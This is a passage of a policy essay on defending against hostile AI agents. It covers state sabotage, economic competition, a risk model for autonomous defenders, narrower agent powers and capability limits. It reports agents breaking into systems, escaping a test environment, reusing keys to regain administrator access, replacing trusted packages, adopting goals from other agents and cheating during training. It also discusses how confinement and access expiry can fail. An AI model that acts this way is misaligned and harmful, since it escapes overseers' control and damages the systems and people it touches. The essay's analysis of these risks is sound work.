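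The most serious objection to early sabotage is escalation. Each side may strike first because it fears that the other is about to. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence, not from their proposal. They are partly right, but a policy of early sabotage gives both sides one more reason to hurry. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, Smith and colleagues found that players who believed in a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses. The US government could carry out those responses only by bypassing its usual procedures, which might otherwise give someone a chance to catch a false alarm.

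Some critics would avoid relying on such threats. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one country could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China were probably only months apart. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. A state with only bounded tools could adopt any of these, though restraint requires the rival to cooperate.

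### Losing ground without an attack

Sabotage might delay one enormous project, but it works poorly against thousands of ordinary agents working in a rival's companies. Suppose those agents design better medical scanners, answer every customer within a minute and file most of the new patents. After ten years, hospitals everywhere buy the rival's scanners, and its competitors have closed. Nobody has broken into anything, so defenders have no intruder to isolate or password to cancel.

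Security measures can stop the rival's agents from stealing designs and help expose fake reviews or secret payments to officials, but they can't stop hospitals from choosing the rival's scanner if it is better. Hospitals can limit their dependence on the rival by keeping a second supplier and enough spare parts to run for a year if the rival stops deliveries.

A country that relies on tools may fall behind in this way while still getting richer. If its economy grows by 3% a year while an equally large rival's grows by 10%, its economy will be 81% larger after 20 years, but the rival's will be nearly four times as large as that. The rival could then outspend it on attacks. If defending costs a third as much as attacking and both countries spend the same share of their income, the slower country can afford an adequate defense for about 17 years, or about 35 years if defending costs a tenth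 as much.

Economic power has limits too. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a huge lead in AI wouldn't let a country safely invade a state with nuclear weapons, or give it much power to coerce one. This is some comfort to the United States or China, but less to a country without nuclear weapons. Fearon also doubts that AI could persuade huge majorities of whatever its owner wanted, and expects more distrust and division instead. A divided public may find it hard to agree on any defense.

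Countries that prefer tools could use their buying power. Suppose a scanner sells for $100,000 and costs $80,000 to make, or $70,000 if autonomous agents run the company. Agents raise the profit on each scanner from $20,000 to $30,000. If countries that buy more than a third of the world's scanners refuse to buy from agent-run companies, a company earns more by staying with tools, unless it can set up a separate branch for those customers. The refusing countries would probably pay more for scanners than other countries, where agent-run companies could cut their prices.

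In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose something similar, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies with common standards for separating military from civilian AI. They expect companies to join partly to keep access to valuable markets. A cartel for bounded tools would be harder to run, because inspectors would have to learn how a company makes its decisions, which they can't do by examining a scanner.

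The rival might also lose its lead. Jackson, who counts the harm from AI incidents against AI's benefits, compares the competition between countries to a marathon. According to RAND's summary of his findings, even modest advantages in resilience and risk management could let a country that is slower to reach advanced AI pull ahead later. Suppose the rival's agents would grow its economy by 10% a year, but their accidents cut that growth to 2%. A careful country growing at 3% would eventually overtake it. If the accidents cut the rival's growth only to 8%, the careful country would keep falling behind.

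## Does the need for defense justify building autonomous AI?

The need to defend against hostile agents is a good reason to let AI act on its own inside the network it protects, on tasks with a clear end. It is a much weaker reason to build agents with open-ended goals, because those agents could cause a catastrophe themselves and building them might push rivals to build more.

### The argument from necessity

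People who want autonomous defenders usually argue first that defenders must be fast, since some attacks are over before anyone can read an alert. Pre-authorized responses are fast enough, but they follow fixed rules that an intelligent attacker can learn and work around. Supporters also argue that if careful developers refuse to build the most capable agents, only careless ones will have them.

The point about fixed rules is the strongest. Suppose a hospital has ten automatic rules protecting its backups, and an intruder needs 20 minutes of trial and error to get around each one. The intruder would reach the backups in 3 hours and 20 minutes, before a security team that takes a day to write and test a new rule could finish one. A defensive agent that added a rule every ten minutes would stay ahead of the intruder.

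But that agent has one task, works only on the hospital's machines and can stop once the intruder is gone. Such a task-limited agent counts as a bounded tool, unless "tool" covers only systems that give advice. Defenders would need an open-ended agent only for harder tasks, such as chasing an attacker across other people's computers for months or outwitting a system far more intelligent than any person.

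After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI advised organizations to "continuously and autonomously use their own red team AI agents". A red team attacks its own organization to find weaknesses. OpenAI's reason is that networks change constantly, and several harmless-looking changes can combine to open a gap. For example, a hospital might bar receptionists' accounts from reaching the infusion pumps. If an engineer accidentally breaks that rule, an agent that tests it every hour will find the gap the same day, while a yearly inspection would take six months on average.

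OpenAI sells AI that can do this work, so it has a commercial interest in the advice. The reasoning is still sound, and it supports a narrower use of agents than the full argument from necessity does. The agents attack only their owner's network, and people decide which rules they should test.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more concerned with who leads the field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as the ones at Hugging Face could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says AI is likely to be "among our best tools for defending against AI that's built carelessly". He thinks pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might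 then build it first. Anthropic likewise argues that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment".

Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He thinks a careful company can make its competitors more careful. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He acknowledges a tension, since this strategy works best for the leading company but staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

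This may well influence other large laboratories that compete for the same staff, but it won't affect a criminal running an open-weight model, who doesn't need to compete for staff. A careless developer's agents also don't disappear when a careful developer builds better ones. The better agents help only if defenders can use them to stop the others.

### Exceptions for competitors

A similar argument appears in companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which they promise safeguards once their models become dangerous enough. If a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, a company can argue that its own safeguards no longer protect anyone.

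OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the competitor has done so. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar exception, which also required the company to acknowledge the risk and urge the US government to regulate. Companies revise these documents often, so the current terms may differ.

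These exceptions could soon matter, because in August 2026 OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's framework.

The conditions are sensible for one company with one competitor, but they might not prevent safeguards from weakening across the industry. If the most careless company's safeguards stop half of all dangerous requests and everyone else's stop 90%, the others could all drop to 51% and still be stronger. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each company applies it to itself and could honestly conclude that its own change makes little difference.

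It is also unclear how often a careful company would need such an exception to keep up. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, while the United States starts with about ten times as much computing power as China. This estimate is rough, and a long pause would affect the race far more. But OpenAI has slowed down without waiting for anyone else. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment.

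A defender doesn't need weaker safeguards just because somebody else has them. A hospital facing more dangerous agents has more reason to want its own software to be reliable.

### How an autonomous defender could make things worse

An autonomous defender can cause harm by persisting at a task it can't complete. In May 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access, which made the task unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI, the agent tried to get online by attacking the server that supplied its software packages. Defensive work includes many impossible tasks, because nobody can prove that a large network contains no intruder. An agent that won't stop until it is certain might start breaking into systems its operator never meant it to touch.

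An attacker could also take over the defender, along with all its access. The events of July 19 show what an attacker could do with that access. Agents that had gained control of part of OpenAI's systems created new entry points for internet traffic, which may have exposed some of the company's internal infrastructure. In another case, an agent replaced a trusted software package with one it controlled, and any machine that fetched the package would have run the agent's code. OpenAI found no evidence that any did. These agents were trying to pass a test, but an attacker who controlled a hospital's defensive agent could do the same things to cause harm.

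After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. It found that the software and instructions that surround the model in ChatGPT can reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. If a model misbehaved in one run in 50 without these safeguards, a hospital that ran 10,000 defensive sessions a year could expect 200 incidents without them and fewer than two with them. However, a red-team agent has to attack systems, so it may not be able to work under all those restrictions.

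The defender may also share the attacker's flaws if developers built both on the same model. OpenAI found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had adopted goals from one another, and a message from one agent could draw another away from its task. An attacker with its own copy of the defender's model could test thousands of messages in private until one worked, then send only that one. If 6,000 hospitals used the same defender, the message might work on all of them.

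Using several different defenders would help. If two independent systems each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both, but two copies of one model might miss nearly the same 10%. OpenAI recommends overlapping and independent controls for this reason.

Even a defender that works perfectly could increase the danger by speeding up the race to build agents. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive steps look aggressive to others, who arm themselves in response. His two essays on pacing call for cooperation with China on safety, but they also support keeping American export controls, which Chinese officials could easily see as hostile.

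Defensive agents make this dilemma worse because most of them can also be used to attack. An agent that can find weaknesses in an American hospital's network for engineers to fix can probably find them in a Chinese hospital's network too, and its owner could redirect it by changing a line in its instructions. A foreign government can see that some defenses, such as air filters, aren't weapons, but it can't see which targets an agent will be given next week. Even if the owner is honest, thieves might steal the agent or its list of unrepaired weaknesses.

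### A model of the decision

A simple model shows how good an autonomous defender has to be. Let *p* be the chance that a serious hostile agent appears, *q* the chance that the defense fails to stop it, and *r* the added chance of a catastrophe caused by the defender's own agent. If *q* is *q*₀ with bounded tools and *q*₁ with an autonomous defender, the chance of catastrophe is about

*p*·*q*₀ with bounded tools, and *p*·*q*₁ + *r* with an autonomous defender.

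The autonomous defender is worth building only if *r* is less than *p*·(*q*₀ − *q*₁). For example, if *p* is 20% and autonomy reduces *q* from 30% to 10%, *r* has to be below 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.1), which is 4%.

This assumes that building the defender doesn't affect anyone else. If building it speeds up the race enough to double *p* to 40%, the risk with the autonomous defender is 4% plus *r*, compared with 6% if people had stayed with tools. The limit on *r* falls to 2%. If the race tripled *p*, no autonomous defender would be worth building, however safe it was.

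| Choice | *p* | *q* | *r* | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded tools | 20% | 30% | 0% | 6% |
| Autonomous defender | 20% | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| Autonomous defender that doubles *p* | 40% | 10% | 3% | 7% |
| Autonomous defender that shares flaws with half of attackers | 20% | 20% | 3% | 7% |
| Agents that stay on their owner's network | 20% | 15% | 0.5% | 3.5% |

All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of any of them. In the fourth row, the defender does no better than tools against the attackers whose flaws it shares. The last row is a guess that limited agents would provide most of the benefit with a small part of the risk. If they reduced *q* only to 28%, they would hardly be worth building.

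The model helps explain why people disagree. If someone is 90% sure that a serious hostile agent will appear, the limit on *r* is 18%, and the race can't raise *p* much. An autonomous defender then looks like a reasonable gamble. But many people who think hostile agents are nearly inevitable, such as Yudkowsky, also think that developers don't know how to build a powerful agent safely, so they would put *r* far above 18%.

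The result also depends on the alternative to the autonomous defender. The 30% represents bounded tools as people use them now. If faster repairs, offline backups and better automatic responses reduced it to 15%, an autonomous defender would need an *r* below 1%. People who argue for autonomy because today's defenses are poor should first consider how much improving those defenses would help.

Developers who each make this calculation separately can do a lot of harm together. If ten developers each build an autonomous defender with an *r* of 1%, well below the 4% limit, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. The benefit comes only once, because *q* can't fall from 30% to 10% ten times. The total risk would be nearly 12%, about twice what it was with bounded tools. A single shared defender would avoid this, but its owner would have a great deal of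 power over everyone else.

### Agents with narrower powers

Several proposals try to get the benefits of an autonomous defender while keeping *r* small. The simplest is to confine the agent to its owner's network, where it can search for intruders, repair machines and test the hospital's defenses but can't reach anyone else's computers. It therefore can't start an international crisis by attacking the wrong server, and foreign governments have less reason to fear it.

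A red-team agent is difficult to confine because its job is to find ways through barriers, which may include its own. OpenAI meant to confine its test agents, but they got out through a server meant to give them software safely. A hospital could run the riskiest tests on a copy of its network that has no outside connection and contains only invented patients. That would work for finding weaknesses in advance, but a defender that responds to real attacks has to work on the real network.

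Another proposal is to limit how long the agent has authority to act. A hospital might give the agent administrator access for an hour during an attack. Unless a person renews it, the access then expires, even if nobody has noticed the agent misbehaving.

Expiry works only if the agent can't issue itself new access. The agents that used leftover keys to regain administrator access at OpenAI could create new access tokens at any time. The hospital should keep the keys that sign these tokens on equipment the agent can't reach. It also has to keep renewals from becoming a formality, because a person who gets a request every hour, day and night, will probably stop reading them.

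In a third approach, people choose the goals and the machine chooses the steps, much as Drexler suggests for military tactics. This keeps human judgment in the choice of goals, where the contests between people and machines gave the least reason to replace it.

But the agent has to keep the goal that people gave it. The agents at OpenAI began by trying to solve their own test problems, and many ended up working for a collective that nobody had authorized. A hospital could reduce this danger by having its agents accept instructions only from a channel they can't write to. It could also start a fresh copy of the agent for each task, so that a bad idea doesn't carry over to the next one.

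If task-limited agents count as bounded tools, these proposals answer the objection to them for any attack that defenders can beat from inside their own systems. Under a stricter definition, where tools may only give advice or follow fixed rules, the proposals amount to a concession that tools aren't enough. The concession is small, because an agent with one task, one network and one hour is much more constrained than an open-ended agent.

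They don't answer it for the other attacks. An agent confined to a hospital can't remove a hostile one from a server abroad, and no setting on the hospital's network would stop someone from releasing a pathogen. A defender with broad authority to pursue attackers everywhere might help in such cases, but that authority also makes *r* large. Sanctions and other deterrents may work if a state or company is behind the attack. If nobody is, the remaining alternative is to prevent anyone from building such dangerous agents.

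### Limits on how capable AI becomes

In late 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic began discussing how to do that. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of progress on one measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed that developers use it for shared safety standards. He acknowledged that publishing the record would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but considered shared standards more urgent.

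Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Under Pachocki's proposal, laboratories would agree on common limits and promise not to pass each one until they could sufficiently understand and monitor what their models do.

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, extended this into a general principle that there should be limits on how far AI exceeds human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI argues that the rules have to be shared so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind. It said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at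 a real competitive cost".

An exception for competitors lets a careful company relax its safeguards when others are careless. A shared limit has nearly the opposite effect, because it requires the others to become careful too, so the company has less need to relax its safeguards.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. But he wrote that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and pointed out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

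Reinforcement learning matters to people who prefer tools because it is where a model learns much of how to act as an agent. OpenAI found that cheating increased over the reinforcement learning runs that contributed to the Hugging Face attack. A limit on perplexity would therefore restrict a harmless adviser as much as a dangerous agent, and a company could stay within the limit while training a very determined agent.

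A limit might still provide more time. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity have improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading laboratories, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a level of ability that would otherwise arrive in one year would take about two. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. Defenders could also use the time, for example to install repairs.

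OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies observe it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Amodei has a more developed answer on checking. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI improves itself, with outside evaluators working inside each company. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

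Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow down. Legislation would partly address this concern if the companies didn't write it, but it would apply only in the countries that passed it.

Any limit is also hard to reconcile with the needs of defense. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and lists defense against cyber threats among the benefits. But Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes a warning from the same post that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

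Both statements can be right if AI that is smart enough to stop any likely attacker is still simple enough for people to monitor. If it isn't, limiting AI's intelligence enough to keep people in control would leave defenders unable to stop an attacker who ignored the limit.
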